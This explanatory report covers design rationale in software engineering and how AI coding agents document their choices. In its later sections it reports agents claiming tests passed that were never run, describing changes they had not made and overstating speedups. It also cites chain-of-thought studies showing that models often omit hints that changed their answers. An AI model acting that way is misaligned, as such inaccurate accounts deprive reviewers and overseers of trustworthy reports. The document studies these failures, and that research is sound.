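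These uses do not prove that the graphs helped people who took no part in the original decision. An engineer preparing for a review has little reason to record what the reviewers already know, although someone maintaining the engine 20 years later may not know it.

Shipman and McCall distinguish between viewing design rationale as argument, as communication and as documentation. Engineers used DRed mainly for the first two and got the documentation almost as a by-product. Horner and Atwood argue that these purposes can conflict, because having to add explanations for distant readers gets in the way of designers who are still thinking. They recommend building each system around one main purpose.

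### What changes when writing is nearly free

An AI agent can turn a few notes into a document like ADR 7 in seconds, which removes most of the work that falls on the writer in Grudin's explanation. If nobody has to spend 17 minutes writing a record, it is worth having even if it answers only one question in the next five years, provided it is correct and someone can find it.

However, Horner and Atwood warn that reducing designers' work often shifts it to reviewers, who may be unable to use the result because it is incomplete or inaccurate. They discuss this in nearly identical passages in two papers, but in the conference paper they describe a major shortcoming of rationale systems as the failure to minimise the original designers' work, and in the chapter as the failure to minimise the reviewers' work. Both statements can be true of different systems, since a gIBIS map was laborious to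 write, whereas a video of every meeting would be laborious to use.

Grudin found the same reversal in recorded voice messages. They are convenient for the sender because speaking is faster than typing, but the recipient cannot skim them and has to listen to the end to be sure of missing nothing important. People tolerated this best when everyone sent as many messages as they received. There is no such balance when an agent writes the records and people read them. If the web shop's agent produced 40 records a week and each took two minutes to read, a reviewer who read them all would spend 80 minutes a week on them, even if only two of the decisions mattered.

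Language models also remove much of the effort of using a notation. In 2005, Buckingham Shum and colleagues called it very challenging to extract useful content automatically from meeting recordings. A language model can now separate the ideas in a transcript, classify and name them, and link them. The team would get a QOC table without stopping to fill one in. But the team could lose some of the understanding that comes from doing that work, such as noticing that nobody had asked what a restart does to the cache. The model might raise that question itself, but someone would still have to read it and care about the answer.

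Interruptions also become less of a problem, because software can record a discussion or an agent's actions while the work continues. Tacit reasons are still a problem, because a model that summarises a meeting has no access to what an experienced developer felt but never mentioned. It can suggest a plausible reason for the developer's choice, but a later reader may mistake this guess for the developer's own reason. Readers of an old record with an obvious gap can at least see that something is missing.

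Making reasons easier to write down does not make it safer to be candid. An agent has no job to lose, but the people who instruct it and approve its work do, and they can tell it to leave out a weakness or delete the sentence themselves. Automatic recording could even make matters worse. Developers who know that software is transcribing a meeting may hold back their doubts until after it ends, and the official record would then look complete while lacking the most important objections.

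Agents should help more with records that are out of date or hard to find. They can search thousands of documents, compare the 4 milliseconds in ADR 7 with the latest measurements, and flag the difference. They cannot decide on the company's behalf whether the 5-millisecond limit still matters. If no one recorded who set the limit or why, an agent will not find the answer in the files, and the team will have to track down the person who knows.

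## Can reasons be recovered after the decision was made?

A team that kept no record of its reasons can still write one later, or have software write one. Some engineers prefer an account written with hindsight, because it is easier to follow than the project's actual history.

### The case for faking it

*A Rational Design Process*, by Parnas and Clements, made the classic case in 1986 for explaining design decisions after the fact. They argue that nobody has ever designed software in a perfectly rational way, starting from complete requirements and having a good reason for every step. Customers do not know exactly what they want, and designers discover important facts only after they have started building. The designers then adapt what they have built rather than throw it away.

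"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" advises software designers to follow the ideal process as closely as possible and "fake" the rest by writing the documents that process would have produced. The paper compares this to mathematics, where the first proof of a theorem is often tortuous. Mathematicians publish a simpler proof that they find later, because readers care whether the theorem is true rather than how it was discovered. Software documentation can likewise leave out how the program was discovered, because people read it to understand the program.

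Although Parnas and Clements use the word "fake", they want designers to write the documents as they work rather than at the end, to treat a decision as made only once it is in the documents, and to correct the documents whenever they find a mistake. They warn that people who document a system late in a project know it so well that the major decisions seem obvious, and they record only the small details they are afraid of forgetting.

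The idealised documents also include every option the designers rejected, with the reasons. But they lose the order of events, because Parnas and Clements want designers to rewrite the affected documents after a change as if it had been part of the original design. The web shop's team would replace ADR 7 with a record in which the cache was the original choice and the database was rejected because its lookups take 9 milliseconds. A newcomer could learn from this not to go back to the database. But if the nightly job that deletes expired sessions from the database were still running, the newcomer would not know why it existed.

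As evidence, Parnas and Clements cite a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft. Years later, testers still used it to choose their tests, and engineers used it to work out what a change could affect. The example shows that careful documentation can stay useful for a long time, but it is weaker support for idealised history, because a requirements document describes what software must do, not how the designers arrived at it.

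### Reasons that hindsight cannot supply

An idealised account is most likely to omit the reasons that a perfectly rational designer would not have had. Parnas and Clements mention two: designers sometimes take on a project to try out a favourite idea, and companies encourage them to reuse software from other projects to save money. If the web shop's developer chose the database partly because of a recent training course on it, an idealised record would include the good reasons (the lookup time, the restart and the price) but not the course. A maintainer might then spend hours looking for the technical purpose of a table layout that the developer had copied from a course exercise.

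Other reasons are respectable but depend on circumstances that soon change. *Design Rationale Capture as Knowledge Acquisition* (Gruber, Baudin and colleagues, 1991) contrasts two examples from mechanical design. Any expert can work out at any time that a designer inserted a bearing to reduce the friction between two components. But if the designer chose one type of component because the other was out of stock that week, the reason would be difficult to recover two years later.

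ADR 7 contains both types of reason. Anyone who knows how servers work can see why server memory was unsuitable for sessions. But nobody could deduce the 5-millisecond limit from the code. A developer who timed the database a year later would measure 9 milliseconds and wonder why the team chose it.

### Explanations built from a model of the design

In the early 1990s, some researchers hoped that software could work out the reasons for design decisions. Gruber and Russell (1995), in *Generative Design Rationale*, doubted that "record and replay" tools, which store designers' notes and show them later, would be adequate. They proposed that software construct an explanation when someone asks for one, using general engineering knowledge and information captured during the design.

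In Gruber's own approach, an engineer documents a device by setting up a simulated demonstration of it at work, choosing the equations that describe its parts, the starting conditions and the behaviour to show. The software then generates an explanation of how the design achieves its purpose. Readers can change the conditions and ask "what if" questions the engineer never anticipated. With a model of how traffic affects lookup times, the web shop's team could have asked when the database would exceed the limit. The software can also detect a missing starting condition and prompt the engineer for it, whereas someone writing prose can easily forget to mention it.

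Catherine Baudin and Jody Gevins, at NASA's Ames Research Center, used a program to infer the reasons for a designer's choice. They gave it a library of components, the design so far, the possible next steps and the step the designer had taken. The program worked out how each possible step would affect the requirements, then listed the requirements that the chosen step satisfied as the likely reasons. The designer could confirm these reasons, reject some or add one that the program had no information about.

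For the web shop's choice of database, such a program would suggest the same reasons as ADR 7, even if the developer had really chosen the database because of the training course. Only the designer can say whether those were the real reasons, so the method needs a designer who is still available and willing to be candid. Baudin and Gevins count it as an advantage that their method could potentially explain any decision, but without a designer to reject the wrong explanations, this would be a reason to distrust it.

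The main practical obstacle was the work of building the models, which Gruber called the major bottleneck. Baudin and Gevins conceded that they might seem to have replaced the problem of capturing rationale with a harder one, and that their approach was easier to apply to routine work with standard components than to innovative design, where rationale might be needed most. As a less laborious substitute, Gruber suggested recording only what depends on what. For example, a satellite designer might note that a stable power supply depends on the type of battery. If someone later changes the battery, the software flags the power supply for checking, though it can't show why the designer chose the original battery.

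### Extracting reasons from commit messages

Some reasons are already written down, but they are scattered through chats, issue trackers and commit messages. To extract them, researchers usually label a sample of sentences by hand, train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on the sample, and run it on the rest. They then link each reason to the code it concerns. Linking is easiest with commit messages, because version control stores each message with the change it describes.

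In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied the part of Linux that shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. They chose it because its developers explain their changes unusually well. They labelled 2,234 sentences from 404 commit messages as decisions, rationale or supporting facts, and a sentence could have several labels or none. For example, one commit gives this component its own limit on how fast it can write to the system log. They labelled the commit's title as a decision and the statement that all components currently share one limit as a supporting fact. The rationale is that another component flooding the log should not hold this one back.

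The researchers found rationale in 98.9% of the commits, but they counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale because these imply that something was wrong with the old code. A maintainer can't learn from such words why the developer chose one fix over another, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that engineers seldom record their reasons. The researchers also agreed with each other less often about rationale than about decisions, scoring 0.60 for rationale and 0.75 for decisions on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

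*Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) describes a classifier trained on these sentences. On Linux sentences it had not seen in training, it correctly judged whether a sentence contained rationale 90% of the time. The best of the three researchers scored 86%, but the comparison favours the classifier because the "correct" labels combined the opinions of all three, so each researcher lost marks wherever a colleague had added a label.

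Accuracy fell to 64% on 1,597 commit messages from five other open-source projects. The paper's other figures imply that about 70% of these messages contained a reason, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right more often. The test data may explain part of the drop, because other researchers had labelled the messages using a different definition and removed the names of files and functions. Still, the result gives little support for using the classifier on a new project without checking its output.

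The next step was to split each sentence into a decision and its reason. Dhaouadi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for this task. When their prompt allowed the answer "None", the model gave it for at least one of the two parts in 23 of 25 trial sentences. That number fell to 2 when they added to the prompt that every sentence expresses both a decision and a reason. On the full set of 774 sentences, the model still left a part blank in 247. Some of its other answers were useless, such as "AFAICS" ("as far as I can see") as the reason for a decision.

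The instruction was true of those 774 sentences because the researchers had already labelled each one as containing both parts. On a new project, a classifier with 64% accuracy would choose the sentences, many of which would contain no reason. The model may invent reasons for those sentences because it has been told there is always one.

Finally, Dhaouadi and colleagues compared the remaining 527 decisions in pairs and found 396 apparent contradictions. In one pair, one commit adds a function and another replaces it. The developers had probably changed their minds, as the web shop's team did between ADR 7 and ADR 12. A list of such pairs could help a maintainer find decisions that are no longer in force, but someone would first have to separate the real conflicts from the ordinary changes.

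Even a perfect extraction tool would find only reasons that somebody had written down. This one also misses any reason stated in a different sentence from the decision.

### Language models that write the missing reasons

A language model can write reasons that appear nowhere in the project's files. In an early test, *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2024) gave models the context section of 95 architecture decision records and asked them to write the decision. It compared their answers with the real decisions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-4 scored 0.849, and the smallest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 0.772.

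These scores are close even though the small GPT models often produced nonsense, so the measure does not separate good answers from bad ones well. Another small model, which the researchers had trained on decision records, scored 0.831. It recommended Python "because all of our projects will require Python to use it". The team's own record said only that the team had decided to use Python. GPT-4 also chose Python, and added that the language is readable and has good libraries for data analysis and web development. These reasons are sensible, but the record does not show that the team had thought of them.

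*DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* describes a more ambitious system that can write a complete record from just the record's title. The researchers trained models on old records and showed them similar examples before each task. On a collection of 4,344 records, this brought the output closer to the real records, again by standard measures of text similarity. But a model given only the title "Sessions in a separate cache" would have to make up the lookup times and the price, because examples from other projects could show it what such a record looks like but not what this team had measured.

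These systems had to produce the decision as well as the reasons. Zhou, Li and colleagues set a task closer to recovering rationale in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*. They collected 100 architectural problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with a decision and the arguments people had given for it. They then gave five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each problem and decision and asked for the rationale. All the material was newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

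The researchers tried three methods. They asked the model directly, asked it to work through advantages and disadvantages step by step, or divided the work among five agents that chose topics, searched the web, analysed, reviewed and summed up. They then compared each argument with those of the human experts. The table gives averages for the five models:

| Method | Arguments per decision | Experts' arguments that the model found | Model's arguments that matched an expert's | Misleading arguments |
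|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4.6 | 63% | 28% | 3.2% |
| Step by step | 5.8 | 68% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Five agents | 5.3 | 72% | 27% | 1.6% |

The scoring partly explains the low figures for matching arguments. The experts gave only about two arguments per decision, so even if a model found both and gave 4.6 in total, at most 43% of its arguments could match theirs. Zhou and colleagues judged most of the models' additional arguments correct and helpful.

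Some of the errors came from weak reasoning. GPT-3.5's explanation of one design included the benefit of running components as separate processes, which uses resources more efficiently, but left out the extra work of passing data between them. It corrected this when the researchers asked it to consider disadvantages. Other errors came from missing information. The experts who explained one project's choice of the Debian operating system considered both its advantages and the time lost rewriting code to move to it from other versions of Linux. The models usually could not supply such points, which come from experience with the project.

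All five models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes like GPT-3.5's. An agent that can search a project's files might also find an old complaint about rewriting code. But if nobody wrote the complaint down, a more capable model will mainly produce a more convincing guess.

### Why a matching reason may not be the real one

Finding every argument the experts gave would show that a model can argue like an expert, but not that it had discovered why anyone made the decision. In the Stack Overflow cases, the experts were people answering someone else's question, and the researchers used answers that the questioner had accepted or that other users had voted for. The questioner may have accepted an answer because it was the easiest to implement, but no one asked why. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is typically no definitive rationale for an architectural decision.

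The GitHub arguments are closer to the decision, since they come from the projects' own discussions. But people who argue for a design in public have the same motives as people who write design documents to dwell on its advantages and leave out reasons such as a tight deadline or a favourite tool.

A high plausibility rating is even weaker evidence that an argument was one of the team's actual reasons. Zhou and colleagues called an argument "helpful" if it was correct and supported the decision, though it might not be the most important reason. An argument can meet that standard when nobody on the team thought of it.

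A second web shop could have the same requirements, prices and lookup times, but a developer who chose the same database because of the training course. A model that sees only the problem and the decision has no basis for explaining the two choices differently. An expert would find the same explanation equally plausible for both, but it would be true of only one.

Maintainers need to know which reasons decided a choice so they can tell when to revisit it. Suppose a team chose a database over a cache that was priced at 60 dollars a month, and a reconstructed record lists that price among five reasons. If the price drops to 5 dollars, the team should reconsider if price decided the choice, but the drop changes little if the team rejected the cache because nobody wanted to look after another service. The record doesn't show which reasons mattered, and adding more correct arguments makes the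 important ones harder to find.

Reconstruction works better for questions that do not depend on what the team was thinking. Sandulu and colleagues used models to look for earlier decisions that a later one relies on. A reader can check such a link by asking what would have to change if the team reversed the earlier decision.

To find out what actually led to a choice, a maintainer needs notes or messages from the time, or the memory of someone who was there. A model can help by drafting possible reasons for that person to correct, as Baudin and Gevins's program did. Researchers can also rerun an AI agent's decision with one condition changed, such as a cheaper cache, to see whether it chooses differently, which nobody can do with a team's past meeting.

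## What do AI coding agents write about their choices?

An AI coding agent writes a lot of text during a task, even if nobody asks it to document anything. If an agent put the web shop's sessions in the database, a maintainer may therefore have notes from the time of the decision, which human teams often fail to leave. How much the maintainer can learn from them depends partly on when the agent wrote them.

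### Text from before and after the choice

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make sure that customers stay logged in when the shop's server restarts. The agent might explain its work in five places:

| Text | When the agent writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before editing the code | "I'll read the login code, then add a sessions table to the database." |
| Commit message | After an edit | "Store sessions in the database so they survive a restart" |
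| Pull-request description | Usually after the last edit | A summary of the whole change, for reviewers |
| Decision record | Before or after, often on request | "We rejected a separate cache because of its price." |
| Final summary | At the end | "Customers now stay logged in. All tests pass." |

An agent writes its plan before it starts the work, but it may already have made its choice by then. In the example, the agent has already settled on the database. If it considered a cache, it did so earlier, perhaps in its chain of thought, which the stored session may not include. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any of the model's thinking, and the typical passage was 40 characters long.

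Agents also plan in two ways. They tend to write a task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and then describe the next few steps in prose once they have read some code. In sessions with both kinds of plan, the two had little in common. On average, agents left 28% of their planned steps undone.

The typical session involved 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and ended with a summary that made four claims. Summaries mentioned about one action in 11, which is no great loss because few developers want a list of every file the agent opened. It is more troubling that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log of its actions. When an agent followed its plan, the summary resembled the log. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so they did not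 show that an agent that planned a cache but built a database table would report a cache. Still, a reader has reason to check the log when the plan and the code differ.

Some summaries contained unsupported claims. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not say how common this was, because their automatic check of such claims agreed poorly with their own reading of the logs.

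Agents can also write decision records. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that extracts decisions, reasons and rejected alternatives from a meeting transcript, criticises its own draft, and writes a record in Nygard's format with an added section for the options. Before writing the record, it looks up technical facts in a knowledge base and on the web. These facts can make the record clearer, but they can also introduce arguments that nobody made in the meeting, and the system leaves people to check the additions. The architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* used AI to write their decision records but insisted on human judgement for the rationale.

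Models often write poor records of decisions when they work from code alone. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026), about two-thirds of the models' answers were two to ten times as long as the decision the developers had documented. One project had a single-line record of a decision about intercepting messages, but the model listed six items, including the order of the filters. Many answers described what had changed without giving a reason.

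Pull requests may not remain the usual place for an agent's reasons. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude, 2026) reviews developers' proposals for coping with the millions of pull requests that agents open each month. Several proposals would move both review and rationale into the conversation with the agent and the stored record of its session. Only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using such a replacement.

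### How often agents give a reason

Most of the evidence on agents' pull requests comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 from projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of these, so totals for the subset mainly reflect Codex. All five agents have had successors since August 2025, which may write differently.

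Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, ran a classifier on the commit messages in this subset. It accepts a message only if the message explains both what changed and why. The table gives averages across types of task:

| Agent | Messages with both what and why | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 66% |
| Cursor | 63% | 67% |
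| Devin | 57% | 55% |
| Copilot | 41% | 45% |
| Codex | 32% | 83% |

For new features, only 19% of Codex's messages had both parts. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research, mostly on messages by people, in which about 56% had both. Some agents were therefore above that figure and others below it. Adding a sentence takes an agent almost no effort, so effort cannot explain why Codex so often left out the reason. Its usual style seems a likelier explanation, since its pull request descriptions were also very short.

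The classifier's standard is also low. The message "Store sessions in the database so they survive a restart" would probably meet it, even though it doesn't mention the cache or the 5-millisecond limit. The classifier does not check for rejected options, so its results cannot show how often agents mention them.

Rabbi and colleagues used the same method on 675 security-related pull requests and found both parts in 70% of the 2,823 commit messages. Codex stayed at 31%, but Copilot included both parts much more often than in the broader sample, perhaps because the reason for a security fix is obvious. Surprisingly, only 46% of the messages with both parts came from pull requests that maintainers merged, compared with 58% of the other messages.

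Codex wrote many of the messages without reasons, and maintainers merged most of its work anyway, so the overall gap in merge rates doesn't mean that reasons put maintainers off. Among Codex's messages, those with both parts had a higher merge rate, at 96% against 88%. Most of the remaining gap comes from Devin, whose messages with both parts had a lower merge rate. The researchers also counted messages rather than pull requests, so a long, troubled pull request with 30 commits counted 30 times.

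Whether maintainers merge a change is a weak test of its explanation. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that half of Codex's pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute, too fast for anyone to have examined the reasons carefully. They associate well-structured descriptions with faster reviews, and Codex used the most headings and lists per 1,000 characters. But by that measure, even one heading gives a very short description a high score.

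*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did, with a similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. People were slightly better at summarising a whole pull request, at 0.88 against 0.86. The researchers scored each commit message by comparing it with one that another model had written after seeing only the changed code, so a message scores higher if it restates the change. "The cache costs 60 dollars a month" would be the most useful sentence in a message about session storage, but it would probably lower the score because the price isn't in the code.

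### When the description and the code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not fit the change. They scored 23,247 pull requests on three simple signs:

- whether the length of the description suited the amount of code changed
- whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests
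- whether the wording suited the type of task

By this measure, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, clearly disagreed with the code. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. When the researchers checked 600 cases by hand, they found that 74% of the descriptions the method flagged were real mismatches, but that it caught only 55% of all real mismatches. If these figures are accurate, the true rate is about 2.4%.

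The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45%, the agent claimed changes it had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained placeholder text.

Maintainers merged 28% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch between description and code, and 80% of the rest. They may have noticed the errors and lost confidence, but some of the mismatched pull requests may have contained nothing to merge. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents wrote the description first and never finished the job. More than half of the mismatches came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3% of those. Unfinished work may not explain the whole difference, because mismatched pull requests were still more likely to be rejected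 after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

None of the three signs can reveal a false reason. An agent could list the right database files, claim that lookups take 4 milliseconds when they take 9, and pass. Claims about speed are easy to test, though, because researchers can run the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. The researchers reran 23 rejected pull requests that had reported a measurement. The claimed improvement held in six cases, held partly in four, and failed in the other 13. One agent had claimed that its code was two to seven times as fast, but it was slower at every size the researchers tried. Another had measured the same version of the program as both "before" and "after".

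Some merged changes did not work either. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In one audio project, a Codex change was supposed to store some calculations so that the program would not repeat them when the user zoomed in. The project's owner merged it after four minutes without comment. The new code never set one of the values it relied on, so the program kept repeating the calculations.

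These samples do not give an overall error rate, because the rejected changes all came with reported measurements and the merged ones all altered a test. The researchers also ran each rejected change only three times, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. Still, the results show that a precise figure in a description is not enough to show that the change works.

### Agents as readers

An agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so it may not remember code it wrote the day before. Developers therefore give agents standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes as a persistent long-term memory. These files typically cover the project's structure, test commands and coding conventions, and they can be short (one Python library's file has only 21 lines).

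Agents load the files automatically. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of 11 agents' source code, Codex combines every AGENTS.md from the project's main folder down to the folder it is working in. Mistral Vibe loads the main file at the start and a subfolder's file when it reads something in that subfolder. A team could therefore write "Do not keep sessions in server memory, because a restart logs everyone out" in one of these files next to the login code, and the agent would receive it when working on that code.

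Agents can also leave notes for themselves. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an agent that organises research material ends each session by adding a few lines to a log, explaining its less obvious decisions. This weakens Grudin's objection that the person who writes a record seldom benefits from it, because the agent writes the notes and the developer benefits from them in later sessions.

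Stored decisions can help an agent check code as well as write it. Su and colleagues had one language model look for places where projects violated their decision records, while three other models checked its reasoning. They concluded that models can help check compliance but do not yet replace human experts on decisions that are not mainly about code. For example, a model could notice that a new function writes sessions to server memory, but it could not determine from the code whether the shop still needs to avoid a monthly bill.

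### Do instruction files improve the work?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Four combinations of agent and model attempted 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with one generated by an agent or, for the new tasks only, with one written by the project's developers. They succeeded if their code passed a set of tests.

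Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the benchmark and 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also increased the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, partly because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring. The researchers recommend leaving out generated files and limiting hand-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation does not cover.

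*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller experiment with two agents and three Python projects, also found no improvement in correctness, though it could not rule out a benefit of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions reduced how often agents ran the full test suite unnecessarily.

Rationale is for more than helping an agent pass tests. An agent that moved the shop's sessions into server memory could pass every test unless one of them restarted the server. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) measured the design directly. An agent built the same application three times with guidance on its architecture and three times without, and guidance raised its average score from 5.08 to 8.42. The unguided agent built a working application with a much simpler structure. Part of the difference was inevitable, because the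 score included adherence to an architecture that the unguided agent had never seen. Still, the result shows that agents can follow written design decisions and will not reliably arrive at the same design without them.

Following instructions closely is a risk when the instructions are out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that architectural guidance helps only if it is right. If the web shop's AGENTS.md still contained an instruction to keep sessions in the database after ADR 12 had moved them to a cache, an agent following it might move them back. An instruction that included its reason, such as "Keep sessions in the database, where lookups take 4 milliseconds", would give the agent a figure to measure again and a chance to notice the mistake. Gloaguen and colleagues compared whole files, so their experiment does not show whether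 adding reasons to instructions makes agents more reliable.

### What writing and reading cost

Agents make records cheap to write but not to read. A rough estimate needs some assumptions:

- A record is 400 words long.
- An engineer takes 20 minutes to write one and costs 60 dollars an hour.
- An agent needs about 530 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge, and a million tokens cost 20 dollars.
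- A reviewer reads 200 words a minute and also costs 60 dollars an hour.

For 40 records, the costs are:

| Writer | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 13 hours 20 minutes, or 800 dollars | 80 minutes, or 80 dollars |
| Agent | 42 cents | 80 minutes, or 80 dollars |

Reading accounts for 9% of the total cost if an engineer writes the records, and for more than 99% if an agent does. Even if the agent's token costs were a hundred times higher, perhaps because it had to reread its whole session first, the 40 records would cost 42 dollars to write, about half the cost of reading them.

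Having an agent write the records can even increase the time people spend on them. Suppose that engineers used to spend 40 minutes a week writing two records, and a reviewer spent 4 minutes reading them. If an agent now writes 40 a week and the reviewer reads them all at the same pace, people spend 80 minutes instead of 44. The team saves time only if the agent writes fewer than 22 a week.

The assumed length is realistic for some agents. In Qi's sample, the median description was 393 words for Copilot, which takes about two minutes to read, and 39 words for Codex, which takes 12 seconds. People may never have read many of the descriptions, which would then have neither taken up reviewers' time nor helped them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human involvement, although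 maintainers may read a description without commenting.

Reading costs less when an agent does it than when a person does, but agents read more often. In an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, instruction files written by developers raised one Claude model's average cost per task from $1.15 to $1.30. A team that gave its agents 1,000 such tasks a month would pay an extra $150.

### Which decisions merit a record

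Few engineers bother to document trivial decisions when each record takes 20 minutes. Agents can write records much faster, so a team that uses them needs a rule for which decisions to record. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over the inspection of individual changes, and proposes protecting the overall design through decision records, design documents and separate architecture reviews. That works only if the records are few enough for people to read.

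It makes sense to write a separate record of a decision if a later developer or agent is likely to undo it without realising the consequences. The choice of where to keep sessions clearly needs one, unlike the name of the sessions table, because server memory is faster and the code does not show why the team avoided it. The nightly job that deletes expired sessions needs only a line in its commit message, with a reference to ADR 7 so that someone who moves the sessions will find it.

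Agents complicate this because they can make important decisions that nobody asked for. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites research on "vibe architecting", in which changing only the wording of a request led agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. A developer who asks for customers to stay logged in may not notice that the agent has added a cache that comes with a monthly bill. A team could therefore require a record whenever a change adds a service, a data store or an outside software library. Software can detect most of these additions, so the team doesn't have to rely on the agent to recognise which decisions matter.

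Raising the decision before the agent writes the code would be better still. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps a lasting record of design decisions and links each one to the code. The programmer and the agent edit this record together. The programmer could then reject the cache before the agent had built anything around it. Minor reasons can stay in commit messages and any sessions the team has kept, where an agent can search for them if someone asks.

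## Does an agent's explanation say what actually led to its choice?

A reviewer can check an agent's description of its changes against the code. A false reason for those changes is harder to detect, because the code may look the same whatever led the agent to write it. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they change one condition of a choice, see whether the model chooses differently, and check whether its explanation mentions that condition.

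Many papers assume that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (CoT), 244 treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

### Changing one condition

Suppose researchers give an agent the session-storage task 100 times, and it chooses the cache 60 times and the database 40 times. They then add the comment "The lead developer likes databases" to an unrelated file and run the task another 100 times. This time the agent chooses the database 90 times. Nothing else has changed, so the comment probably accounts for about 50 of those choices.

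Of the 90 explanations for choosing the database, 15 mention the comment. The other 75 mention only lookup times, restarts and the price of a cache. Even if all 15 came from runs in which the comment changed the agent's choice, about 35 explanations left out what decided it, though every statement in them may be true. The researchers cannot tell which 35 they are because, even without the comment, the agent would have chosen the database in some of the runs.

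Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a biasing feature to a set of reasoning questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always (A), or suggesting that a supposed expert favoured one answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested ones, but their chains of thought did not mention the feature. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post critical of this literature, accepts that Turpin's comparisons rule out the simplest picture of chain of thought, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

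Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably did not affect it. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a different conclusion and checks whether the model follows it or gives a reason for rejecting it.

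These tests show whether a model used its written reasoning, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning is true. Lanham's team points out that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. An agent could choose the database immediately because of its price and then write a paragraph that correctly gives the price as the reason, and cutting that paragraph would not change the choice.

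### How often models mention a hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied Turpin's method to reasoning models. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the experiment and repeats it on other models. Chen's team took multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science and added six types of hint, such as an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer.

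Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer than those that included it, so a long and careful argument doesn't show that a model has disclosed everything that influenced it.

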